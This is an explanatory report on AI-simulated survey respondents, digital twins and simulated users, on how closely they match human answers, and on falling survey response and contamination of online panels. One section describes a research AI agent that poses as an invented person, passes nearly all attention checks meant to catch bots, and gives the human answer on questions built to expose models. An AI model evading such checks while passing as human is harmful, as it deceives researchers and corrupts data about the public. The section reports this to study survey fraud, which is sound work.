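# Human Ground Truth When Surveys, Interviews and User Tests Are Simulated by AI

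## What is human ground truth, and how is it simulated?

Human ground truth is the recorded answers or behavior of real people who are identifiable at least in principle. Anyone can use it to check predictions about people. It comes from opinion polls, research interviews, behavioral experiments and product tests. In the past few years, researchers and companies have begun to put the same questions to large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, and to use the output in place of human answers. A simulated respondent, which vendors also sell as a "synthetic respondent", is a set of answers that a model produces in place of a person. Silicon sampling means building a whole survey sample from simulated respondents. Much of the appeal is the lower price. Tewari (2026), in *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, cites a provider that charges tens of thousands of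 dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people.

In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) compared simulated and human answers to the question of whether American adults approve of Donald Trump's performance as president. They did the study for Verasight, a firm that sells surveys of real people and so has a stake in the result. The result from 1,000 simulated adults was within 2.1 percentage points of the result from a pool of about 15,000 human interviews, which is roughly the gap one would expect between two ordinary polls.

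The two percentages are nearly the same, but the human figure is evidence of what a set of people told a pollster between May 2025 and March 2026, while the simulated figure is evidence of what one model, given certain inputs, predicts for people with certain traits. The simulated figure is evidence about the public only to the extent that the model is right about them. Checking this requires independent evidence, meaning evidence whose errors do not come from the model or claim under test. A second language model trained on much the same text would be a poor check, because the two models could agree by making the same mistake.

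### What a sample of people provides

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Courtney Kennedy, who directs survey methods at Pew Research Center, explains the procedure in its *Q&A* (2026). Pew picks addresses at random from a list of US homes and writes to them by post, so nobody can volunteer. Because the selection is random, researchers can calculate the likely size of the sampling error. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p answer yes, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 people and an even split, the margin is about 3.1 percentage points.

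The margin of error covers only chance in who gets selected, so it doesn't account for people who decline to take part, for instance. The response rate, the share of selected people who answer, depends heavily on where one starts counting. For Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 87% of the invited panel members answered, 5,119 people in all, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. The cumulative rate, which also counts everyone who turned down the original invitation to join the panel or later left it, was 3%. Pollsters compensate by weighting the answers. If young men are scarcer among the respondents than in the population, each young man's answer counts for more. That works only if the young men who answer resemble those who don't.

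An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed themselves up to take surveys, usually for pay. Nobody knows what chance each member of the public had of joining, so the margin-of-error formula has no sound basis. Kennedy acknowledges that opt-in polls can be as accurate as probability polls on a question like presidential approval among all adults. Opt-in polls are less accurate for young adults and rare behaviors.

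Silicon samples violate the formula's assumptions in another way. Their makers can draw the profiles at random from census records, but every answer still comes from the same model. Going from 500 to 5,000 respondents should cut the margin of error from about 4.4 points to 1.4. When Morris and colleagues made the same increase in their simulated sample, the average error fell from 6.8 points to 6.7.

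### A demographic profile

The simplest way to simulate a respondent is to describe a type of person to a model and ask what that person would answer. Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced this method under the name silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many* (2022; published in *Political Analysis* in 2023). They used GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and the records of real participants in American surveys. For each participant, they wrote a short first-person backstory that included race, gender, age, ideology, party, churchgoing and other traits. They then added an unfinished sentence, such as "In 2016, I voted for", and measured the probability the model assigned to each candidate's name as the next words. If the Republican's probability was above one half, they counted a Republican vote.

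Let V be a vote and B a backstory. The share of a population that votes a certain way is

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B),

that is, how people with each backstory vote, times how common the backstory is, added up over all backstories. Internet text over-represents some kinds of people, so a model left to itself will get P(B) wrong. Argyle and colleagues therefore took P(B) from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and used the model only for P(V | B). Human data supplied the mix of people, and GPT-3 supplied their votes.

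"Out of One, Many" claims less for silicon samples, its term for survey respondents simulated by a language model, than some later users have. It says that the method does not let a model simulate a specific individual, and that researchers must first establish "algorithmic fidelity", meaning that attitudes and backgrounds are related in the model as they are in the human groups concerned. It presents silicon samples mainly as a way to try out question wordings and pick hypotheses before paying for human respondents. Using the model for one of the paper's studies cost $29.

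The method has changed little since. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, started from an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some headlines carried an AI-generated credibility label. For each rating, the researchers wrote a prompt with the participant's political affiliation, any other demographic details available, the headline and any label, and the model returned a single number. The prompt contained none of the participant's earlier ratings. The researchers used the human ratings only afterwards, when they compared the two sets of results.

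Usually each call to the model counts as one respondent, but repeated calls may not reproduce the correct distribution of answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives an example in which a model picked the same option in all 200 calls, although it correctly gave a 70–30 split when asked to describe the distribution. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the model for probabilities, so that one simulated adult might be 65% likely to approve of Trump, 30% likely to disapprove and 5% likely to be unsure. How to collect answers is one of many design choices. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, examined four: the model, its randomness or reasoning setting, the amount of demographic detail, and the way the model chooses a point on the answer scale.

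The Verasight simulation also shows how much a "synthetic" poll can depend on human data. Its 1,000 profiles came from real Census Bureau records. Those records contain no political information, so Morris and colleagues used statistical models fitted to the 15,000 interviews to estimate each profile's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and news habits. They put the cost of that many interviews at $65,000 to $70,000. The same pool supplied the human percentages for the comparison. The language model was not given the answers to the test questions, but any skew peculiar to Verasight's panel would have affected both the simulated and human results, so the comparison could not have revealed it.

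### A digital twin

A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from one real person's earlier answers or interview, and it has to predict how that person would answer new questions. Argyle and colleagues came close to this when they gave GPT-3 eleven of a participant's survey answers and asked for the twelfth, but they evaluated the results only in aggregate.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI voice interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours, following an existing script on life history and social issues and adding its own follow-up questions. The transcripts are human ground truth because people gave the answers, even though an AI asked the questions. The participants then completed the core of the General Social Survey, a standard American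 questionnaire on attitudes, along with a personality inventory, five economic games for real money and five experiments.

The researchers question a twin by giving a model the person's interview transcript, survey answers or both, and telling it to answer as that person. The current version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers leave the person's answer to the target question out of the prompt, and they dropped test questions that overlapped heavily with the interview. Park and colleagues estimate that the transcript still contains the answer to about one test question in ten, because the person mentioned it while talking about something else, and that the model could infer an answer from the interview for another four in ten. For example, someone enrolled in school probably has no workplace supervisor. For the remaining half or so, the model presumably relies mostly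 on its general picture of similar people.

Two weeks later the participants took the survey again and repeated 79.5% of their answers. This is the sensible benchmark for a twin, since a simulation shouldn't be expected to predict people's answers more consistently than they repeat them. Twins with both interview and survey data matched 72.8% of participants' answers, compared with 60.4% for simulations that had only a demographic profile.

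*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used only questionnaires. Over four rounds, 2,058 people answered more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and purchases, which took each person about two and a half hours. The researchers split each person's record into three files. The first describes the person and is the only one included in the model's prompt. The second contains the person's answers to 88 test questions, and the third contains their answers to the same questions in the final round, to measure how consistent they are. The withheld answers are independent evidence about the twin because the person gave them before the twin was created.

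Twins have limits that better models would not remove. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every twin a "lossy representation" by design, because no set of inputs captures a whole person. The data also become outdated. Toubia and colleagues began collecting theirs in January 2025, so their twins may not reflect participants' later changes of job or political party. They recruited through Prolific, an opt-in platform, while Park and colleagues filled demographic quotas from a recruitment panel. Even perfect twins of these participants would still represent the kind of people who join such panels.

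### A simulated user

A simulated user is an AI model that plays a customer or user in a product test or interview. In *Generative Agents*, Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) ran a small virtual town with 25 AI characters and asked each of them which other characters they knew. Six of the 453 answers were invented, which the researchers could establish because the simulation contained the correct answers. A company that asks a simulated customer about a new toothpaste can't check the answer this way, because it wants to know what real customers think.

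*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method for such tests that PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive. The model reads a product idea and writes a short reaction in the role of a customer, instead of picking a number on a scale. Software then turns the reaction into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and compares it with reference statements that stand for points on the scale. The closer the reaction is to a statement, the more weight that point receives, so each reaction produces a distribution of purchase intent across the scale. The human ground truth was 9,300 responses from 57 surveys on personal-care products, and the method largely reproduced their ranking of the products.

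Digital twins can also serve as simulated shoppers. Toubia and colleagues had people decide whether to buy each of 40 products at random prices and gave the same choices to their twins. They also named ten firms already selling customer insights from silicon samples, including the long-established pollster Ipsos. Rossi, Harrison and Shklovski (2024), in *The Problems of LLM-generated Data in Social Science Research*, note that researchers have used model output for prototyping and for direct analysis in place of human subjects. Simulated users vary enormously in how much human evidence they are based on. One may draw on an interview with a real customer and another on an invented life story, in which case the only customer answers involved are any the model picked up in training.

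### Measurement and forecast

In *Frontiers in Making up People*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) draws a distinction between measurement and forecasting that is useful for sorting these uses. He says a measurement has to be tied to something that exists and can be quantified, while a forecast predicts a quantity that doesn't exist yet, such as the number of votes for a candidate. Forecasters don't have to interview anyone. Some experts predict elections from presidential approval, economic growth and incumbency, and the vote count later shows how accurate they were. Recht suspects that pollsters could drop their interviews, keep the statistical models they use to adjust them, and still predict elections well, although they would no longer be measuring anything.

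A silicon sample is a forecast of what a survey would find. Morris and colleagues call theirs "predictions, not measurements". Such forecasts can be useful. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes researchers who first run a planned experiment on simulated participants to catch confusing instructions, guess the direction of an effect and choose among designs. They then run the chosen design on people, so a wrong forecast loses them only a little time.

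Problems arise when researchers stop collecting human answers. In a common approach that Hullman and colleagues call validate-then-simulate, researchers show that a model matches people on some questions and then rely on it for related questions that nobody has put to people. A match on the first set doesn't guarantee a match on the second. The simulation that closely matched Trump's approval missed by 12.8 points on whether people had heard about recent events in Venezuela. For a study meant to confirm a hypothesis, Hullman and colleagues recommend calibration, which means correcting a model's predictions with a set of real human answers.

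Polls can also be seen as partly forecasts. A survey with a 3% cumulative response rate relies on weights and on assumptions about the people who didn't respond. A century after Walter Lippmann wrote about public opinion, Recht sees no satisfactory account of what a poll percentage represents, and when a silicon sample and an online panel disagree, he asks which of them is right. But the formula from Argyle and colleagues shows how polls differ from silicon samples. A pollster who weights a survey adjusts P(B), the mix of people, but still observes P(V | B), because members of each group gave the answers. A silicon sample predicts P(V | B). If a group has changed its mind since the model's data were collected, a poll can detect the change from the group's own answers, while a simulation can do so only if someone supplies the news and the model draws the right conclusion from it. A bad poll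 may well be further from the truth than a good simulation, but it can serve as a check because its errors have different causes.

### Substitution and contamination

AI can reduce the amount of human evidence through synthetic surveys and fake respondents. Dimock (2026) lists these as separate problems in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, though public discussion often treats them as one.

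Substitution is the open or knowing use of simulated respondents in place of people. The organization loses the data it would have collected by interviewing them. Anyone who knows how it got its numbers can discount them, and human data collected elsewhere remain as good as before.

Contamination happens when AI-generated answers enter data that should come from people. The number of completed questionnaires stays the same or rises, but an unknown share no longer comes from people. Opt-in panels are the most exposed. In Kennedy's hypothetical example, a fraudster with five bot accounts, each taking 200 surveys a day at $1 apiece, would earn $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel could also let a chatbot answer, but would earn about $22 a month, with one account and about two surveys at $11 each. Kennedy distinguishes both cases from "bogus respondents", real people who click through a survey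 for the money and tend to say yes to everything, so their answers are poor evidence of what anyone believes.

Even a small amount of contamination can change a survey's result. If 40% of the public approves of a policy, and 50 of 1,000 questionnaires come from bots that always approve, the survey will show 43% approval. A larger sample from the same panel would not help if the share of bots stayed the same. Contamination also affects how simulations are checked, because researchers often judge silicon samples and digital twins against panel data. If some of those "human" answers came from a language model, a simulation could score well by matching that model's output.

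## Is the supply of real human answers shrinking?

People are much less willing to answer surveys than they were a generation ago, and the decline began long before anyone could buy a simulated respondent. Researchers don't necessarily get fewer answers as a result, because a statistics office can approach more households to make up for refusals. But this costs more, and the office can be less sure that the people who answer resemble those who don't. AI may reduce the supply of human answers further, by contaminating survey data with machine-generated answers and by replacing human respondents. Refusal is by far the best documented of these causes, because official agencies publish their response rates.

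### Refusal

The UK's unemployment rate comes from the Labour Force Survey (LFS), whose interviewers try to question each household five times over about a year. Curtis (2026) writes in *We don’t know how many people are unemployed* that more than eight in ten selected households took part in the early 1990s and under six in ten in 2019. During the pandemic, telephone calls largely replaced visits, and by 2021 only about 30% of households gave a first interview. That rate has hardly recovered, and the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which runs the survey, reports 33.4% for Great Britain in January to March 2026. Many households drop out after the first interview, so the rate across all five was 25.1%. City AM's *New labour force survey could be delayed to 2027 amid falling participation* gives response rates of 39% for 2019 and 13% for 2023.

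Most of the missing households refused to take part. In early 2026, 44.7% of eligible households in Great Britain refused outright, and interviewers failed to reach another 13.2%. The ONS recorded a further 10.2% as refusals to headquarters, but that category overstates deliberate refusal. Until December 2025, it also included households that had failed to respond twice in a row, which the ONS then didn't try to interview in the following round.

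The equivalent American survey, the Current Population Survey (CPS), started with a higher response rate. It covers about 60,000 households a month and produces the US unemployment rate. *More than Missing Data* (Miller and Pitts, 2026), an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, reports that the CPS response rate was 90% in 2013, 82% in February 2020 and below 70% in 2024. The rate fell by a little over one percentage point a year before the pandemic and, after a partial recovery in 2020, by more than two. Employers have also become less likely to respond. The response rate of the monthly payroll survey fell from 62% in 2015 to 42% in 2025, according to *Federal Statistics* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits the US government for Congress.

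The CPS response rate fell to 64% in November 2025, the lowest in recent history according to Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?*. Part of that drop was administrative, because the federal government had shut down that autumn and the Census Bureau sent no letters to households before the November interviews. By February 2026 the overall rate was back in line with its earlier downward trend, but Miller and Pitts found that households that had joined the survey before the shutdown were offsetting lower response rates among those that joined afterwards. The earlier households were mostly answering at or above the expected rate, while the newer ones fell short in 12 of 13 comparisons, though not all the gaps were statistically significant. The last of the earlier households will leave the sample by January 2027, so the overall rate will fall faster if the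 newer ones remain less likely to respond.

The main reasons for nonresponse have little to do with AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the US figures, lists them in *CPS Response Rates*: people worry about privacy, interviewers have trouble reaching them, and some are unavailable even after an interviewer makes contact.

The General Social Survey (GSS), which Park and colleagues used to test their digital twins, was also losing respondents before chatbots became popular. *Response Rates and Representativeness* (Morgan, 2020) reports that its response rate fell in 2016 and 2018 by more than its board had expected. For the 2024 survey, *GSS 2024 AmeriSpeak Oversample* (Wells, Sparkman and Bautista, 2026) reports a response rate of 44.6% and 3,309 completed questionnaires in the main sample. The survey's staff then added 677 Black, Hispanic, Asian and Pacific Islander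 respondents from AmeriSpeak, a standing panel recruited by probability sampling. Of the panel members invited, 19.5% answered, and the cumulative response rate was 3.5%, close to Pew's 3%.

Adding these respondents changed 91% of the national estimates by less than one percentage point. This is mildly reassuring about samples with very low response rates, but it is a weak test because the panel members made up only 17% of the combined sample. Even quite unusual answers from them would have had a limited effect on the total.

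### Effects on published statistics

Nonresponse can make a statistic less precise, because fewer people answer, and biased, because the people who answer differ from the rest. The loss of precision is easy to see in the United States. Miller and Pitts cite an estimate that the unemployment rate must now be averaged over two months to be as precise as a single month's rate was when response was above 90%. Until April 2025, the BLS required the survey to be precise enough for a monthly change of 0.2 percentage points in the unemployment rate to be statistically significant. It then relaxed the threshold to 0.3. GAO also found that the BLS had stopped publishing employment figures for some small industries, such as breakfast cereal manufacturing, partly because too few employers respond and partly because manufacturing has shrunk.

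Bias is the more serious problem, since interviewing more of the same kinds of people does not remove it. The evidence on bias in the CPS is fairly reassuring. The studies GAO reviewed found little bias in the unemployment rate, though none covered the period after 2021. The BLS says its estimates remain reliable. Brookings thinks falling response rates have probably not biased the main economic statistics, and cites one estimate that bias may not appear until the response rate drops below 30%.

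Some findings point the other way. Miller and Pitts cite research finding that people who were unemployed or outside the labor force were more likely to be missing from later interviews, which would make unemployment look too low. Brookings describes a study that linked the CPS to tax records and found that the survey had overstated incomes since 2020. The Census Bureau responded by publishing corrected weights.

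The tax study could detect this error because many people who decline a survey still have tax records, which provide independent evidence of their income. Researchers have no comparable records of whether someone without a job is looking for one, which the unemployment rate depends on, or of what people think of a president or a new toothpaste. A 25% response rate is therefore a bigger worry for an opinion survey than for an earnings survey, even if the bias is the same size, because researchers can't use such records to measure and correct it.

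In the UK, response to the Labour Force Survey (LFS) fell so low that the Office for National Statistics (ONS) suspended labour market publications based on it between October 2023 and February 2024. The statistics also lost their official accreditation from 2024. The ONS then raised payments to respondents, hired interviewers and selected more households. According to ONS (2026), the survey's dataset grew from about 44,000 people in mid-2023 to 80,078 in early 2026, only 5% below its size at the end of 2019. The ONS nearly restored the number of answers by paying for more attempts, as the British public is hardly more willing to give a first interview than it was in 2021. About one in four eligible households now responds.

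The ONS imputed the data for about 11,000 of those 80,078 cases, or 14%, generally by carrying forward what the household had said in its previous interview. Among the answers about people aged 16 and over, 37% came from another member of the household. Neither practice is new or hidden, and both use something a real person said. Still, they mean official human data include some predictions (a person who had a job in January probably still has one in April), and the share of these can rise when fieldwork goes wrong. In May 2026 an error left the survey's telephone operation short of staff and added roughly 4,000 carried-forward cases. When the ONS removed a similar number and recalculated, the unemployment rate changed from 4.87% to 4.76%.

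The larger sample has returned the employment rate to its pre-pandemic range of precision, but not the unemployment rate. Users still have trouble reconciling the survey with other sources. Curtis points out that in November 2026 official unemployment fell to 4.6%, while the number of people claiming unemployment-related benefits rose and tax records showed 32,000 fewer employees. These sources measure different things, so some disagreement is normal. Curtis also blames unreliable data for years of overstated concern about British productivity. The ONS now thinks productivity grew almost twice as fast in the decade after the financial crisis as it had previously reported. Curtis doesn't show how much of that revision, if any, is due to people refusing surveys.

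The GSS has mainly lost comparability between years. The survey has tracked American attitudes since 1972, mostly through face-to-face interviews, but it moved to the web in 2021 and has used a mixture of methods since. NORC, the research organization that runs the survey, recommends in *What's New in 2024* that anyone reporting results from 2021, 2022 or 2024 warn readers that apparent changes in opinion may come from the changed methods. Researchers testing whether a language model can track changes in American attitudes since 2018 have thousands of human answers for comparison, but they can't easily tell how much of the difference between years is real.

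### Budget cuts

The UK's experience suggests that spending more on surveys can make up for much of the public's refusal to take part, so budget cuts do more damage when response rates are low. In the United States, several long-running academic surveys depend on the National Science Foundation (NSF). The White House's proposed 2027 budget would cut the agency's funding by more than half, according to NISO's *April Brings Funding Cut Proposals, Board Firings to the National Science Foundation* (2026).

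The NSF's leadership has also moved to eliminate its directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences. The American Political Science Association (APSA, 2026) objected, noting that the directorate supports the GSS and the American National Election Studies. Argyle and colleagues took the mix of people in their silicon samples from the election studies, so eliminating the directorate would cut support for data used in simulation as well as in conventional research. The Population Association of America (PAA, 2026) warned that the future of the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, the world's longest-running family survey, is unclear if the directorate is eliminated. *Future remains uncertain for U.S. federal funding of behavioral, cognitive science* (McMurray, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the NSF announced $1.5 billion in funding opportunities, none of them from the directorate.

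These are threats to future data, and none of the four sources reports that a survey has closed. But because of the government shutdown, the Census Bureau never conducted the October 2025 CPS. That month has no household survey data, and measures that compare people's situation with a year earlier are also missing for October 2026. To address refusals, the BLS and the Census Bureau plan to let households answer the CPS online from 2027, but officials told GAO that funding constraints may delay the full version.

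### Contamination

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent survey response came from a person. Westwood built an AI agent that fills in online surveys in the role of an invented person. In 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which researchers use to catch bots and careless respondents, the agent passed 99.8% of the time. When a question asked humans to give one answer and language models another, it always gave the human one.

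That experiment shows what someone could do cheaply with a 2025 model, and newer models are more capable. Westwood thinks AI fraud is probably occurring but says there is no precise measure of its extent. The agent named 74.8% of US state capitals correctly, which is too good for a typical person, and it never agreed with two of the statements on a questionnaire about the desire for social chaos. These answers suggest that a sample with many such respondents would look better informed and less antisocial than the public. *Synthetic respondents and the illusion of human data* also argues that contamination can make extreme attitudes look rarer than they are.

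The highest estimate in circulation is that up to 45% of some survey responses reproduce AI output. It comes from Raluca Rilla, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, and her colleagues, and Liu (2026) reported it in *AI与人*, in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. The figure is a maximum and includes people who used AI only to improve their wording, although Liu writes that more often the AI did everything from signing up to submitting the answers. Liu does not say which surveys or questions the researchers counted, so the figure can't be read as the share of bots in a typical opinion poll.

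In a 2024 sample from Prolific, the opt-in platform where Toubia and colleagues recruited people for their twins, about 34% of participants said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions, which ask for text. This figure is widely quoted, including by Westwood and by Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, but it comes from a single study. Westwood also quotes an estimate from Research Defender, a company that checks survey data, that 31% of raw responses are fraudulent. That estimate covers all kinds of fraud, before survey companies remove the cases they detect, and Research Defender benefits from concern about fraud.

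Between August 2025 and March 2026, Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, about what they had seen in their own data. A hundred of them had collected written answers from crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, and 44 of those 100 had noticed answers written by AI. That is 44% of researchers, not 44% of answers, and a researcher could be counted after noticing one suspicious answer in a thousand. The survey also misses any AI answers that researchers didn't notice. The share was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing, perhaps because they are better at spotting AI text or just because they have run more studies.

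Their methods of spotting it were not very reliable. Most relied on a writing style that seemed typical of AI or on suspiciously quick completion, and only five of the 44 used detection software, which also makes mistakes. Twenty-five said they had excluded the suspect answers, and six had kept them and treated them like any others. Keeping AI text contaminates the data, but excluding answers because of their style may discard answers from real people who write in a polished or formulaic way. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted to using generative AI for parts of the survey about AI use.

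AI has clearly affected written answers on crowdsourcing platforms, probably a large share of them in some studies. This is much weaker evidence about multiple-choice questions, which make up most opinion polls, because people have less reason to ask a chatbot for help ticking a box. The danger for those questions is fully automated respondents, and the evidence on how common they are in online panels is conflicting, according to Silver Bulletin, the statistician Nate Silver's newsletter on polls and forecasts.

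### Why opt-in panels are more exposed

How a panel recruits its members affects how much damage one dishonest person can do. One person can open several accounts on an opt-in panel, but Pew Research Center chooses whom to invite and gives each member a single account.

Someone trying to influence an opt-in survey of 1,000 people could supply 0.5% of the answers with five fake accounts, or 5% with fifty. A dishonest member of Pew's panel would have supplied one answer out of 5,119 in its 2026 survey on AI, or 0.02%. To reach 5%, about 256 of the members selected for that survey would have had to cheat independently, with little to gain. The panel is protected mainly by being hard to join, so its protection does not depend on recognizing AI text and should not weaken as models improve.

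It protects against mass fraud but not against a genuine panel member who asks a chatbot for help. That risk will grow as official surveys move online to make answering easier. The planned web version of the CPS may bring back some households that won't talk to an interviewer, but it also removes the interviewer, who could at least tell that a person was answering.

Opt-in polls are popular because they are cheap, while recruiting a random sample takes letters, reminders and often phone calls or visits. Contamination of opt-in polls makes random samples more valuable, while refusals make them more expensive. A university department that can no longer trust its usual crowdsourcing platform may be unable to afford a random sample, and could end up collecting fewer human answers even though it has no interest in simulating them.

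### Who sells and buys simulated respondents

Aaru, a New York start-up that simulates populations with AI agents, has been valued at $1 billion. Silver Bulletin reports that the clients Aaru talks about include the accounting firm EY and McDonald's, and that the survey company Qualtrics and the pollster Ipsos are developing synthetic panels. In Britain, Electric Twin builds simulated audiences from its clients' customer data. *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) reports that the polling company YouGov bought Yabble, an early seller of synthetic responses, in 2024, and that the research firm Savanta now offers simulated individuals and focus groups.

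Some of the largest sellers of human answers have begun to sell or develop simulated ones, which shows that established firms expect demand for them. But much of the information about adoption comes from sellers. A valuation reflects what investors think a company may earn, and a famous client may have bought one trial project or many. We can't tell from either how many surveys the clients have simulated, or whether they would otherwise have interviewed anyone.

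Simulated answers cost much less than human ones. Argyle and colleagues spent $29 on running GPT-3 for one study. Pew gives its panel members an average of $11 per survey, so $29 would pay only two of them. At that rate, paying 5,119 respondents would cost about $56,000, before any spending on recruitment or staff. Opt-in answers can be much cheaper. The 15,000 interviews that Morris and colleagues used cost less than $5 each. Aaru's co-founder Cameron Fink says that its simulations are much faster and cheaper than polls. Silver Bulletin doubts his claims about accuracy but accepts this one.

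Counting only running costs overstates the saving when a simulation needs human data. Electric Twin's co-founder Ben Warner describes starting with a large amount of data on, for instance, 5,000 people and predicting how they would answer another question. Someone had to collect that data and will have to do so again when it becomes outdated. The cost per simulation can still be very low if many simulations draw on one human survey.

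### Has simulation displaced human surveys?

Simulation can't explain the fall in official response rates. British households were already refusing the LFS in growing numbers between the 1990s and 2019, and the CPS response rate was falling from 2013. Official agencies are still trying to interview people, and the main obstacles are refusal, difficulty reaching them and money. Governments also show little sign of wanting to replace these surveys with simulations. Jon Nash, co-founder of the opinion research company Prime Radiant, told Key that policy clients have very little interest in synthetic data because it lacks credibility.

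Political polls have survived as well. In 2024 Fink predicted that no traditional poll would exist by the next general election. Less than seven months before the 2026 midterms, Silver Bulletin was still collecting new polls every day. The Democratic pollster John Hagner said that any campaigns using simulated voters were "keeping it incredibly quiet", so the practice may be more common than it appears.

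Substitution is most plausible in commercial research, because a company can stop interviewing its customers without telling anyone. Most of the people Key interviewed said that human research would never go away, and those building simulations repeatedly described simulations as filling gaps. The builders have a commercial reason to say so, since many of their potential clients and partners sell human research. But Key also reports that businesses use synthetic audiences to test ideas they don't want leaked, which doesn't reduce the number of human answers if the company would never have shown the idea to strangers anyway.

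The Public Sentiment Institute, a small American polling outfit, added 114 AI agents to an online sample of 373 people, so 23% of its "respondents" were simulated. This reduced the supply of human answers if the institute would otherwise have paid for 114 more interviews. If it would have published a poll of 373 people anyway, the agents only made the poll look larger. We can't tell which is true from the published sample size.

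Cheap simulation could increase the demand for human answers. Silver argues that when AI makes statistical inference cheaper, original data become more valuable, because competitors can all buy the same model but not the same interviews. He would spend more on reaching voters who rarely answer polls if he were running a campaign. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, a computer scientist at Princeton, told Key that the established approach combines simulated and real respondents. AI interviewers may make it cheaper to question real people, and AI laboratories also buy human data.

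Silver's argument is strongest for organizations that lose something when they are wrong, such as a campaign in a close race. It is weaker for an agency that quickly needs a plausible chart for a presentation. Whether human data collection grows or shrinks depends on how much of the industry's work is of each kind, which we can't tell from the examples in Silver Bulletin and Key. A good test would count completed human interviews at companies before and after they adopt simulation, and compare them with similar companies that don't adopt it. Total industry revenue or the number of "surveys" would be misleading. For example, a company that replaces ten human surveys with five human and fifty simulated ones runs more than five times as many surveys, but only half as many with people.

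Fintan Smith, a former YouGov researcher who co-founded the polling start-up Convergent Opinion, told Key that simulation could work for a routine market research tracker but might fail on anything novel. Trackers repeat the same questions at regular intervals, so their results are often predictable, and a manager can easily conclude that the next round isn't worth the money. But the long series of human answers from trackers also lets researchers see unexpected changes. If companies start replacing human surveys on a large scale, trackers are a likely place to begin.

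## How closely do simulated respondents match real people?

Simulated respondents can come close to the national result on political questions that pollsters often ask. They are less accurate on unfamiliar questions and about the views of particular groups, and they are poor at predicting how individuals differ. A simulation will therefore seem much more accurate if it is tested only against national percentages than if it is tested against individuals' answers.

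*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) used ChatGPT to simulate answers to the American National Election Studies. The average answers were close to the human averages, but individual answers varied less. The links between people's traits and their opinions were also often wrong. Researchers estimate these links with regression coefficients, which measure how much an answer changes with, say, age when other traits stay the same. According to Willem Sleegers's overview *AI-generated survey data*, 48% of the coefficients were wrong. Some had the opposite sign, so a trait that went with warmer feelings toward a group among real people went with cooler feelings in the simulation. The same prompt also gave significantly different results over three months.

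That test used a version of ChatGPT that is now several generations old. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) point out that later research has generally cited the test as an example of language models performing well, although Bisbee and colleagues meant it as a warning.

### National opinion

Morris and colleagues tried three other simulations before the one that came within 2.1 percentage points on Trump's approval. In the first, they gave a small OpenAI model short descriptions of 1,500 real people from Verasight's panel and asked it to predict their answers to three questions. It missed Trump's approval by about four points, a tolerable error. But on a less familiar question, whether to limit local zoning rules so that more homes get built, the simulation had the wrong side ahead, and almost none of the simulated respondents answered "don't know".

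The second study added voting records, each person's view of Trump's tariffs and a newer model, which improved some results and worsened others. In the third, GPT-5.2 answered 52 questions on health care, education, technology and other subjects on behalf of 2,000 people. The average error, meaning the average gap between the simulated and human percentages for each answer option, was 14.5 points. Morris and colleagues left out questions that let people choose several answers, because the simulation did so badly on them. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* highlights options that more than 5% of people selected but the model selected less than 1% of the time.

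For the fourth study, the researchers tried to build the strongest simulation they could, using GPT-5.4, census records and the 15,000 earlier interviews. The average error over 16 political questions fell to 6.6 points, but errors varied a lot between questions.

| Question | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Which party's candidate for Congress people would vote for | 1.8 |
| Trump's approval | 2.1 |
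| Easier immigration for high-skill workers | 4.1 |
| Whether the military operation in Iran is a good use of tax money | 4.6 |
| New tariffs | 5.3 |
| Single-payer health care | 6.5 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 |
| Trade-offs in the federal budget | 11.0 |
| How much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela | 12.8 |

Averaging the gap over the answer options makes the largest errors look smaller than they are. The Venezuela question had five options, so an average gap of 12.8 points adds up to 64 points. To match the human result, 32% of the simulated answers would have had to change to a different option, compared with about 3% for Trump's approval.

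Real polls have errors too, so Morris and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 people at random from their own interviews to see how far an ordinary poll of that size would miss by chance. The simulation's error was close to this benchmark on Trump's approval and the vote for Congress, but clearly larger on most other questions. The benchmark is somewhat too strict because it includes only random sampling error, and real polls also have other errors.

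When the researchers told the model to reason through each person's party, ideology, past vote and other traits before answering, the average error fell from about 8.0 points to 6.7. Asking the model to estimate national opinion directly, and then shifting the individual answers toward that estimate, also helped, especially on recent events. If the model's direct estimate improves on the answers of 1,000 simulated people, simulating them may not add much.

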